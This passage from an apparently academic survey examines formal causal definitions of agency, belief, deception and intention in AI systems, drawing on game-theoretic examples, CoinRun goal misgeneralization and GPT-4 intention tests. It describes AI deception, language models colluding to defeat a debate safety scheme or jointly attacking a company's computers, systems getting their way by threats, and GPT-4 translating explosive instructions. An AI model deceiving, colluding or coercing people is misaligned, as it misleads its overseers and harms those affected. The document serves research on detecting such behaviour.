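To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested each ability separately. For the tower task, they asked a model to estimate the height of one block by taking as many noisy measurements as it liked. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up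 the environment's responses, so the results may be of little use for judging the newer systems that have since replaced the ones tested.

These results create a problem for running the adaptation test on a language model. A model that does not respond to a change might be able to work out the right response but not try to. Everitt and colleagues' method can help distinguish this from a lack of ability, but only for a goal that the experimenters gave the model, and only if they have divided the task into the right abilities.

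Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The two measures above support a weaker conclusion. Each depends on things the experimenter chooses, such as a utility or a list of abilities, but experimenters who make the same choices should get about the same number.

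### Where the grouping of decisions fails

Even when two modellers agree on the variables, the final step of the discovery procedure can assign those variables to the wrong agents. This step amounts to colouring the diagram, because diagrams of games usually show each agent's decisions and utilities in one colour. Kenton and colleagues give two examples of this error, both of which violate the first assumption of their theorem.

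In the first, a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe. The human makes two decisions based on her preferences, and the robot makes two based on what it sees her do. All four decisions affect one utility, which the human and the robot share. Terminal edges connect that utility to all four decision rules, so the procedure assigns the decisions and the utility to one agent, which leaves nobody in the model to oversee the robot. Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised graph is correct and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest that a condition about what each agent remembers might separate the human and the robot, but they leave this for future work.

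In the second example, an agent disappears. Suppose a mill chooses the quality of its flour, and better flour costs it nothing extra. A bakery decides how much to order before seeing the flour. The quality affects the bakery's profit, and the order size determines the mill's income. When the experimenter tests the mill, she holds the bakery's ordering rule fixed, so quality makes no difference to the mill's income. The mill has no reason to respond to anything, so the procedure labels both the quality and the mill's income as chance nodes.

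A real mill might know that bakeries order more from mills with a policy of selling good flour. It would then choose its policy to increase its income, although no single delivery affects what it earns from that order. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of reasoning, and Kenton and colleagues ask which agents would learn it. Threats can have the same structure. Punishment for a refusal comes after the victim has chosen, so it may not affect anything the threatener wants. The policy of punishing influences the victim's choice. A procedure that fails to recognize the mill as an agent could therefore also miss a system that gets its way by threatening people.

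### When a group is one agent

Kenton and colleagues' grouping step merges any decisions that share a utility into one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues instead count a group as one agent if a model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does. Philosophers have often asked for more. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for example, require a group to have something like beliefs and motives, and to be able to process them.

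Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller first decides which detailed variables correspond to each simple variable, and also supplies two translations: τ, which converts values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, and ω, which converts changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones.

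There are then two ways to predict the effect of a change *y*. One is to make the change in the detailed model, find the equilibria and summarise the results with τ. The other is to make the translated change ω(*y*) in the simple model and find its equilibria. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both ways give the same probabilities for every change that ω covers and when nothing changes. If there are several equilibria, the whole set of predictions must match.

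The actor-critic system passes this test. In the detailed model, the critic predicts the expected reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. In the simple model, a single agent picks the action with the higher expected reward. The choice depends on the same two numbers in both models (0.41 and 0.62 in the earlier example), so the chosen action is the same however the experimenter changes the states and rewards. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right. If the critic is poorly trained, the two models could choose different actions.

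Two agents that share a utility can't always be modelled as one. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for each. But two separate agents could both settle on 0, because either would lose by switching alone. The two-agent model has a second equilibrium that the one-agent model lacks, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction.

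If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether two agents with a shared goal count as one depends on how each expects the other to respond.

The researchers' simulation of countries voting on pollution approximated the same test. Each citizen's utility was *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. They gave each country a utility of the same form with its own coefficients *A*, *B* and *D*. A country that maximises this utility pollutes at the level *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

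The rule designed to encourage honest voting was partly guaranteed to give a good result. It maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so each country is exactly an agent and any remaining error comes from fitting the model. The result for median voting is more informative because that rule has no such guarantee. Under median voting, the average error for each country was between 0.021 and 0.035, compared with 0.131 to 0.479 for a forecast of no change.

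Treating countries as agents did not help predict the outcome when a random citizen decided for each country. But once a citizen has been chosen, the country acts like an agent with that citizen's utility. The model had to make its prediction without knowing which citizen had been chosen, so its failure is not good evidence that these countries lacked goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope to apply the theory to groups of language models. One safety proposal has two models argue against each other, which could fail if they were pursuing a shared goal. The researchers suggest that theorems could rule this out in some cases, and offer the one they proved as a simple example. But that theorem covers only groups whose parts never adapt, and debaters adapt to each other. The theory also describes groups that have reached an equilibrium, which systems that learn together may never do.

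Suppose hundreds of language-model agents exchanged messages and attacked a company's computers together. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, we could call the group one agent only if we showed that a single goal predicts how the group as a whole responds when its circumstances change.

### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some arbitrary choices. They start from a definition with four parts, and argue that each part needs such a choice:

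- **An agent has a boundary.** A person using a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- **An agent is the source of its actions.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' own statement that the answer depends on which variables are in the model.
- **An agent has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C, so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
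- **An agent adapts.** A fixed policy changes its output when its input changes, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so an observer has to decide which changes count.

They conclude that if each part of agency depends on the frame, then so does agency. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one could compare frames by how well they predict or explain.

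The third point is weaker once an observer can run experiments. If someone changes what the broken thermostat's output does, the output stays the same, so assuming the thermostat has a goal adds no predictions beyond those of "it always outputs 20". Abel and colleagues themselves note that the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour arises when nobody can intervene.

The best reply to the whole argument comes from causal abstraction. Modellers can choose their variables freely, but whether the resulting model predicts correctly depends on the system. The one-agent and two-agent models of the actor-critic system both predict how the action responds to changes in the states and rewards. The model that treats the actor as a chance node does not, so it is wrong, even though it looked reasonable. Modellers can therefore compare frames by their predictions, and some disagreements about who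 the agents are result from a mistaken model.

This reply does not pick out a single correct frame. Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no restrictions on which changes a simple model has to cover, and say any further ones should come from the context. Their one-agent model of the actor-critic system does not cover changes to the critic. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.41 and 0.62, the action would no longer depend on the reward, and the one-agent model could not represent this change. A regulator who wants to know whether the system will try to influence the world can use the one-agent model, but an engineer who plans to replace the critic needs the two-agent model.

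## What does it mean to say that a decision node believes something?

A modeller who has chosen the variables and found the decisions among them still has to work out what each agent believes. Under the behavioural test that Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent believes a proposition if two conditions hold:

- The agent acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true.
- The agent would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

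A proposition can be any statement about the values of variables, including combinations with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that believes a false proposition has a false belief.

The second condition rules out beliefs that don't affect what the agent does. So an operator with orders to keep the pumps running no matter what she learns does not count as believing that the system is sound.

Both conditions concern what the agent would do after an observation that it may never make. One way to find out is to add an information link from the proposition to the agent's decision, hold the other agents' policies fixed, and let the agent choose a new policy. This test applies only to something that can choose a policy. A stuck fuel gauge that reads "full" doesn't believe that the tank is full, because the model doesn't specify what the gauge would choose to show if it could observe whether the tank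 was full. Sahbane and colleagues therefore adopt Kenton and colleagues' account of agents as systems that would adapt.

An experimenter testing a language model with fixed weights could put the observation in the prompt. But a model that was very sure the pumping station was sound might dismiss the sentence "the station is faulty" and act as before. It would then fail the second condition, and the experimenter would conclude that it had no belief, when its belief was unusually firm.

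### The war game

The pumping station's numbers come from a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller sees its type, then defends or retreats. A target agent sees that choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

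Suppose the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller has four possible policies that don't involve chance:

| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The signaller's best response is to always defend. The target then earns 0.9 on average by sparing the signaller and 0.1 by attacking, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

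A target that never attacked would also earn 0.9 against a signaller that always defends. But the signaller would then start retreating when weak, which would earn it 3 every time. The target could then earn 1 instead of 0.9 by attacking whenever the signaller retreats. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the target would respond to a retreat, even though the signaller never retreats in it.

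When a weak signaller defends, the target spares it, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. The target would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. When the signaller is strong, the target has the same belief and is right. In the game's other equilibrium, the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. The target still falsely believes that a weak signaller is strong, because it spares the signaller but would attack if it had observed that the signaller was weak.

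### A bluffer with no belief about itself

The same test implies, more strangely, that the signaller has no belief about its own type. It does the same thing whichever type it sees, like the system that always reports "all clear", so the second condition fails for both "I am weak" and "I am strong". Sahbane and colleagues say only that the signaller does not believe it is weak. For deception, they require that it not believe it is strong, which follows from the two conditions for belief in the same way.

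This seems wrong, because we would ordinarily say a bluffer knows it is weak. The test also gives the same result for three different signallers that always defend: one that knows it is weak, one with a faulty sensor that wrongly shows it is strong, and one with no information about its type. Someone using the definition to identify deception may not mind that the knowing bluffer has no belief, as long as it doesn't believe its own bluff. The signaller with the faulty sensor is a more serious problem, because in the ordinary sense it believes it is strong, as its behaviour suggests.

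The signaller lacks this belief partly because the model gives it only one decision. Suppose it could also send secretly for reinforcements, and would do so only if weak. A weak signaller would defend and send for help, but if it had seen that it was strong, it would have defended without sending for help. By the same test, it now believes it is weak.

Sahbane and colleagues' other game shows that one decision can be enough if it depends on the facts. The signaller sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to the target, which bets on the original number. Usually the signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. In those cases it reports the next number up, so if it sees 0, it reports 1. It would have made a different report if it had seen a different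 number, so it believes, correctly, that the number is 0. The target's best policy is still to follow the reports, because they are right nine times in ten, so it bets on 1 and falsely believes that the number is 1.

### Belief as probability in a subjective model

Economists and philosophers often treat belief as a matter of degree and infer it from a person's preferences. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, extend this approach to beliefs about causes. They start with a person's ranking of interventions, which can be simple ("set the interest rate to 5%") or conditional ("if unemployment is high, cut the rate, and otherwise leave it alone"). From this ranking, they construct a causal model, a probability distribution over the outside factors the model doesn't explain, and a utility for each outcome.

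Halpern and Piermont infer what an agent believes from whether she values an extra intervention. Suppose the pumping station is faulty, and the operator can either switch the system off, or switch it off and also keep the station dry by some other means. If she is indifferent, they infer that she believes switching the system off already keeps the station dry. If she prefers the second option, she must think the station might still flood.

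They prove that a ranking fits some causal model, with the person maximizing expected utility in it, exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. One is a general consistency condition on preferences. The other four say, roughly, that:

- for any setting of the outside factors, the person takes at most one overall state of affairs seriously
- every intervention leads to some definite value of each other variable
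- setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing
- influences between variables never form a loop.

More than one causal model may fit a person's preferences. If an operator doesn't care whether the station floods, her preferences can't show what she thinks the switch does. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique, for all circumstances the person considers possible, if and only if her preferences always single out one value for each variable after each intervention.

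This method needs a lot of information, because the operator has to rank interventions she may never be able to carry out, and watching her at work reveals only the option she likes best. The theorem also covers only one-step decisions, and the axiom about a single state of affairs implies she has no doubts about the equations themselves.

### When the evidence contradicts the model

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, allow an agent to be unsure which causal model is right. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives no answer when the agent sees something to which it had assigned probability zero, so they also give it fallback beliefs in the form of a conditional probability system, which specifies what the agent will believe after any evidence. The agent does not need to be aware of its fallback beliefs, which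 are the modeller's description of how it would react.

One of their examples is a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty eliminates the snakes and gives him a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. He hasn't considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. The snake population grows, his utility is −5, and his model cannot explain this result, so he falls back on a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

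In another example, the members of a community perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. In their model, the ritual gives them a utility of 9 and skipping it gives 0, so they never skip it, and the sun rises each day as they predict. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the best action given the agent's beliefs produces only evidence that leaves those beliefs unchanged.

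They prove that beliefs and actions always reach a steady state if there is no randomness and the true model is among those the agent could come to consider, because each change of mind eliminates at least one of finitely many models. With randomness, an agent may never settle down. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers that each pay out half the time. The agent is sure that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which. If it keeps pulling the lever it thinks is better, it will see payouts only half the time and conclude that the other lever is better. After enough pulls of that lever, it will switch back, and it will keep switching forever.

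The behavioural definition cannot directly cover a belief that the sun would not rise without the ritual, because that is a claim about an equation and Sahbane and colleagues' propositions concern only the values of variables. A modeller could get round this by adding a mechanism node for how the sunrise depends on the ritual. The community would then count as having a false belief about that mechanism, because it would abandon the ritual if it observed that the sun rises regardless.

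### Causal models recovered from robust behaviour

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study how much an agent must have learned about how its environment works if it copes well with changes. The changes replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing it, shifting it by a constant or flipping it, and can be mixed at random. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the agent's utility function and its optimal policy under every such mixture can work out the causal graph, and all the probabilities, for the variables that influence its utility.

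The target in the war game illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an outsider knows the target's payoffs but not the probability *p* that the signaller is strong. She tells the target that a saboteur will make the signaller weak with probability *q*, and the signaller goes on defending regardless. The signaller is now strong with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the target should start attacking when this falls below one half. If the target switches at *q* = 4/9, the outsider can solve *p* × 5/9 = 0.5 to get *p* = 0.9.

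If the target makes mistakes, the estimate of *p* is less precise. A target that loses up to 0.1 on average through its mistakes might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.39 and *q* = 0.5, giving estimates from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, although weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to do well under these changes.

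The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect its utility by way of other variables. The target meets this condition. The signaller does not, because its decision influences the attack.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, or the agent would have no reason to learn about it.
- The agent must do well under changes to all the relevant variables, including ones that it cannot see.
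- The result holds for "almost all" environments. It fails in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects only how spread out the utility is and not its average.

Richens and Everitt expected that the first assumption could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up whose title includes the claim that robust agents learn causal world models "even under mediation", so the result may now cover decisions like the signaller's.

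Behaviour in a single environment reveals much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from an AI system's internal causal model. In its example, a medical system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients in its training environment, where treatment 1 works 60% of the time and treatment 0 works 40%. Two causal models fit this experience perfectly but make different predictions for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Someone who observed the system only in training couldn't tell which model it has, and so couldn't predict which treatment it would choose for these patients. Bellot and colleagues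 show that observing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. They also prove that if the system knows only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state in full, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can recover an estimate *P̂* from the agent's policy alone, with

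|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if *P* is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.063 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.032 when *n* is 201. The outsider gets the estimate by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way it is equipped to treat as more likely to succeed.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that it must reach in its next step without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities. The method can still work when its assumptions fail. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low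 average error.

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Success at many goals also doesn't always reveal the direction of causation. If two variables change together at each step, the transition probabilities are usually the same whichever one influences the other.

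The theorems also recover how the environment actually works, not what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues see this as an advantage over representation theorems like Halpern and Piermont's, since one can fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. But it makes their main result poorly suited to studying false beliefs, because an agent that meets its conditions can't be far wrong about how its environment works. They also offer a variant in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error.

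### Where the three notions disagree

The behavioural test, a subjective model and a model recovered from robust behaviour can give different answers about what the same agent believes. For example, suppose a homeowner buys fire insurance although she thinks the chance of a fire is only 1 in 500. She would have bought the insurance if she had observed that her house would burn down, but not if she had observed that it wouldn't. In a model where insurance is her only decision, the behavioural test therefore implies that she believes her house will burn down.

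| Agent and question | Behavioural test | Subjective causal model | Model recovered from robust behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: is this weak signaller strong? | Yes, a false belief | Strong with probability 0.9 | Signallers are strong 90% of the time |
| Weak signaller: am I weak? | No belief | Certain that it is weak | Not covered by the 2024 theorem |
| Homeowner: will my house burn down? | Yes | Probability 1 in 500 | The actual risk, if she responds well to changes in it |
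| Ritual community: does the ritual make the sun rise? | Yes, if the model has a mechanism node for the sunrise | Certain that it does | No guarantee, because the community acts on a mistake |

Adding decisions to the model would help with the homeowner, as it did with the signaller. If the model also included whether she moves her furniture out, she would no longer be acting as though she had observed that a fire was coming, nor would she be acting as though she had observed that her house was safe. She would therefore have no belief on the matter, which reasonably describes someone who is unsure. Behavioural beliefs thus depend on the frame, just as agents do.

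In the war game, the target has an accurate model of the world but still holds a false belief. It knows that one signaller in ten is weak, and it has met a weak one. The payoffs determine how sure it must be to count as believing that the signaller is strong. It spares any signaller that is more likely to be strong than weak, so the threshold is one half. A modeller who uses subjective probabilities has to choose the threshold directly. The target gives a probability of 0.9 that the signaller is strong, so at a threshold of 0.85 it has a false belief about the weak signaller. At 0.95, it doesn't count as believing that the signaller is strong and has only taken a sensible risk.

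## Is intention judged in the agent's model of the world or in the modeller's?

Deception requires that the target has a false belief and that the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision. Whether an agent meant to cause something depends on what it expected to happen. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention for a structural causal game with one agent and one decision. Such a game can represent either the agent's beliefs about the world or the world as it is, and the paper gives a definition for each reading.

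Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the objective model, the pedestrian and the uncle are one person, so running over the pedestrian brings about the death that Louis wants. In Louis's subjective model they are two people, and running over one does nothing to the other. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle in the accident, which matches the subjective model.

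The loss of control complicates the example, because skidding into someone is hardly a decision. In a clearer version, Louis has just enough control to choose between hitting a tree and hitting the pedestrian, and he picks the pedestrian to save his car, still not knowing that it is his uncle. Now only his mistaken belief can explain why he did not intentionally kill his uncle.

### The subjective definition

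Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it did. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is only a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

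The full definition has four steps, and the modeller carries out all of them in the agent's subjective model:

1. Choose a reference policy π̂ that the agent could have followed instead of its actual policy π.
2. Choose some variables and, for each one, the settings of the random terms in which to hold it fixed. In those settings, the variable takes the value it would have had under π, even though the agent now follows π̂.
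3. Check that the reference policy has become at least as good as the actual one: E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂ with those outcomes held fixed].
4. Check that no smaller collection of variables or settings would have been enough.

If a collection passes, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes in it.

The fourth step matters when an agent has several reasons. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3 overall and keeping the money is worth 0. If she would get one of the benefits without donating, keeping the money is worth 2 and she still prefers to donate. If she would get two, keeping the money is worth 4 and she prefers to keep it. Any two benefits are enough to change her choice but one is not, so all three are among her reasons. Donating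 also puts her on a mailing list for a newsletter, but she does not intend to get the newsletter, because two of the benefits are enough without it.

In the altered Louis example, suppose Louis values his uncle's death at 100 and an undamaged car at 10, and is indifferent to strangers. In the objective model, hitting the pedestrian gives him 110 and hitting the tree gives 0. Hitting the tree would be as good only if both the death and the undamaged car were guaranteed, so he intentionally causes both. In his subjective model, where the pedestrian is a stranger, hitting the pedestrian gives him 10. Guaranteeing the undamaged car is then enough to make hitting the tree as good, so his only intention is to save the car.

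### The recommender and its reference policy

Ward and colleagues' main example is a content recommender. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the recommender can see which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the recommender's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

A recommender that always shows addictive content scores 1. A reference policy of showing everyone comedy scores 0.5, because only the comedy fans watch. Guaranteeing that the drama fans watch too would raise the reference policy's score to 1, so relative to this policy, the recommender intentionally causes drama fans to watch. It does not intentionally cause comedy fans to watch, because they would have watched anyway. If the reference policy is instead to show everyone the genre they don't want, the recommender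 intentionally causes both groups to watch.

The most natural comparison is with a helpful recommender, which shows people what they prefer, but this gives the oddest result. The helpful recommender also gets 1, so it already does as well as the addictive one without any outcomes being guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that must be guaranteed is therefore empty, and the addictive recommender has no intention at all relative to the helpful policy. The definition explains why it shows addictive content instead of something nobody wants, but not why it shows that instead of something the user would like.

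Ward and colleagues also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. The graph must therefore have a path from the decision through the outcome to a utility, which is also the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. The causal link need only exist in the agent's model, so the word "causes" can mislead. Under this definition, a community that performs a ritual to make the sun rise, and would skip it if the sunrise were guaranteed, intentionally causes the sunrise.

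### An earlier definition

Much of this comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They also judge intention by the agent's own probabilities and utilities, and compare an action with a reference set of alternatives. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs. Each pays a salary worth 5 to him and takes effort that lowers his utility by 1. The first would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job. When this choice is compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but when it is compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her.

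Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdicts about intention also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, he intends the collision but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, he intends the death. They think the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. On that view, an agent's subjective model includes its own choice of variables, or frame, and Louis's frame contains two people where the objective frame contains one.

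The two definitions differ over which value of a variable the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask which variables the agent wants to affect, and then say it intends the best value it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be outside the agent's control. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward. Ward and colleagues argue that, under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Under their own definition, it intentionally causes watching only when the user watches because of the content it chose.

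Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the modeller to judge blame using the probabilities the agent should have had instead of the ones it did have. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may sincerely think it is safe. What he intended depends on his own beliefs, but how much to blame him is better judged by what a doctor who had read the warnings would believe.

### The behavioural definition

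Because an outsider usually can't inspect a system's beliefs or utilities, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition of intention that needs neither. The experimenter takes the objective model, guarantees some of the outcomes that the system's policy produces, and lets the system choose again. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if it now chooses a different policy and no smaller collection of outcomes and settings would have made it do so.

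They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every intervention. It must also choose its policy over the reference policy only when its policy gives strictly higher expected utility.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing a policy's outcomes does not change what that policy earns. If an optimal system switches policies after the guarantee, the new policy must earn at least as much as the old one, which is the comparison in the subjective definition. Conversely, if the reference policy now earns more, an optimal system will abandon its old policy. The second condition deals with ties. Once the recommender's user is certain to watch, every policy earns 1, so without this condition a recommender that kept showing addictive content would seem not to have intended the user to watch.

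Both definitions in this theorem use the same causal model, so the theorem alone does not connect the agent's model of the world with the modeller's. Ward and colleagues make that connection through robust optimality, citing Richens and Everitt's result that an agent that copes well with enough changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

### A controller with a mistaken model

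The definitions can give very different results when an agent's model is wrong, as a simple example shows. A controller at a pumping station decides whether to open a valve. It believes that opening the valve keeps the station dry and that leaving it closed causes a flood. In fact, someone has fitted the valve backwards, so opening it causes the flood. The controller's utility is 10 if the station stays dry and 0 if it floods, minus 1 if it opens the valve.

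In its own model, the controller gets 9 by opening the valve and 0 by leaving it closed, so it opens the valve, and the station floods. If it had been sure the station would stay dry anyway, it would have left the valve closed and got 10. By the subjective definition, it intended to keep the station dry.

An experimenter using the behavioural definition starts from the policy's actual outcome, a flood. She tells the controller that the station will flood whatever it does. Opening the valve would now waste 1, so the controller leaves it closed. Because its policy has changed, the experimenter concludes that it intended the flood.

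| Definition | Model | Verdict on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The controller's | It intended to keep the station dry |
| Subjective formula | Objective | It intended nothing, because leaving the valve closed was already better |
| Behavioural | Objective | It intended to flood the station |

The controller violates robust optimality, since it really gets −1 when it could have had 10. A controller that could learn would stop opening the valve after a few floods, and the disagreement would disappear. The behavioural definition is therefore least reliable for one-off events and unfamiliar situations, where an investigator may most want to know what a system was trying to do.

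### CoinRun

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to other researchers' experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, an agent trained on normal levels ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with coins in varied places learned to go to the coin.

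If the coin is directly in front of the agent, getting it is practically guaranteed. The first agent still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not been running there to get the coin. The second kind of agent no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that checking every smaller collection of outcomes is infeasible, and for the first agent they claim only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

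A mistaken belief could also explain the first agent's behaviour. An agent that wanted the coin but was convinced that coins are always at the far end would run past one in front of it. Without robust optimality, the test can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong model.

Later work has sought training methods that avoid the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training an agent to approximately maximise expected reward can give it the wrong goal, and that training it to minimise its worst expected shortfall from the best possible result prevents this. In simulated grid worlds, methods based on the shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

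### GPT-4 and the translation request

To test what GPT-4 intended, Ward and colleagues gave it a prompt, added a statement that guaranteed an outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed. In one prompt, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

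They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting, so it had not intended to make the user say "apple". When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", which suggests that it intended the means as well as the end.

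The test gave a wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. Its behaviour changed once the user was guaranteed to know how to make the explosive, so on a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may have translated the text without connecting it with explosives, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach anyone. Or GPT-4 may have known what the text was, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional.

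In both explanations, the sentence had an effect besides guaranteeing an outcome. An experimenter could check this by naming the explosive without adding that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the original result would be no evidence of intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the more general problem that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

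Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close enough to robustly optimal for their theorem to apply approximately, because it adapts to its prompt and handles many kinds of tasks. The translation case is some evidence against this, as is Everitt and colleagues' later finding that most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same test into multiple-choice questions for GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models. A model might suggest a painkiller for a headache, then have to choose again after learning that the user had already taken one. It scored a point if both choices were helpful and the second was different. Larger models did better, and the best came close to a perfect score. On questions where a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a user's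 boss to free up the boss's job, no model consistently chose the unethical option when it was needed and avoided it otherwise.

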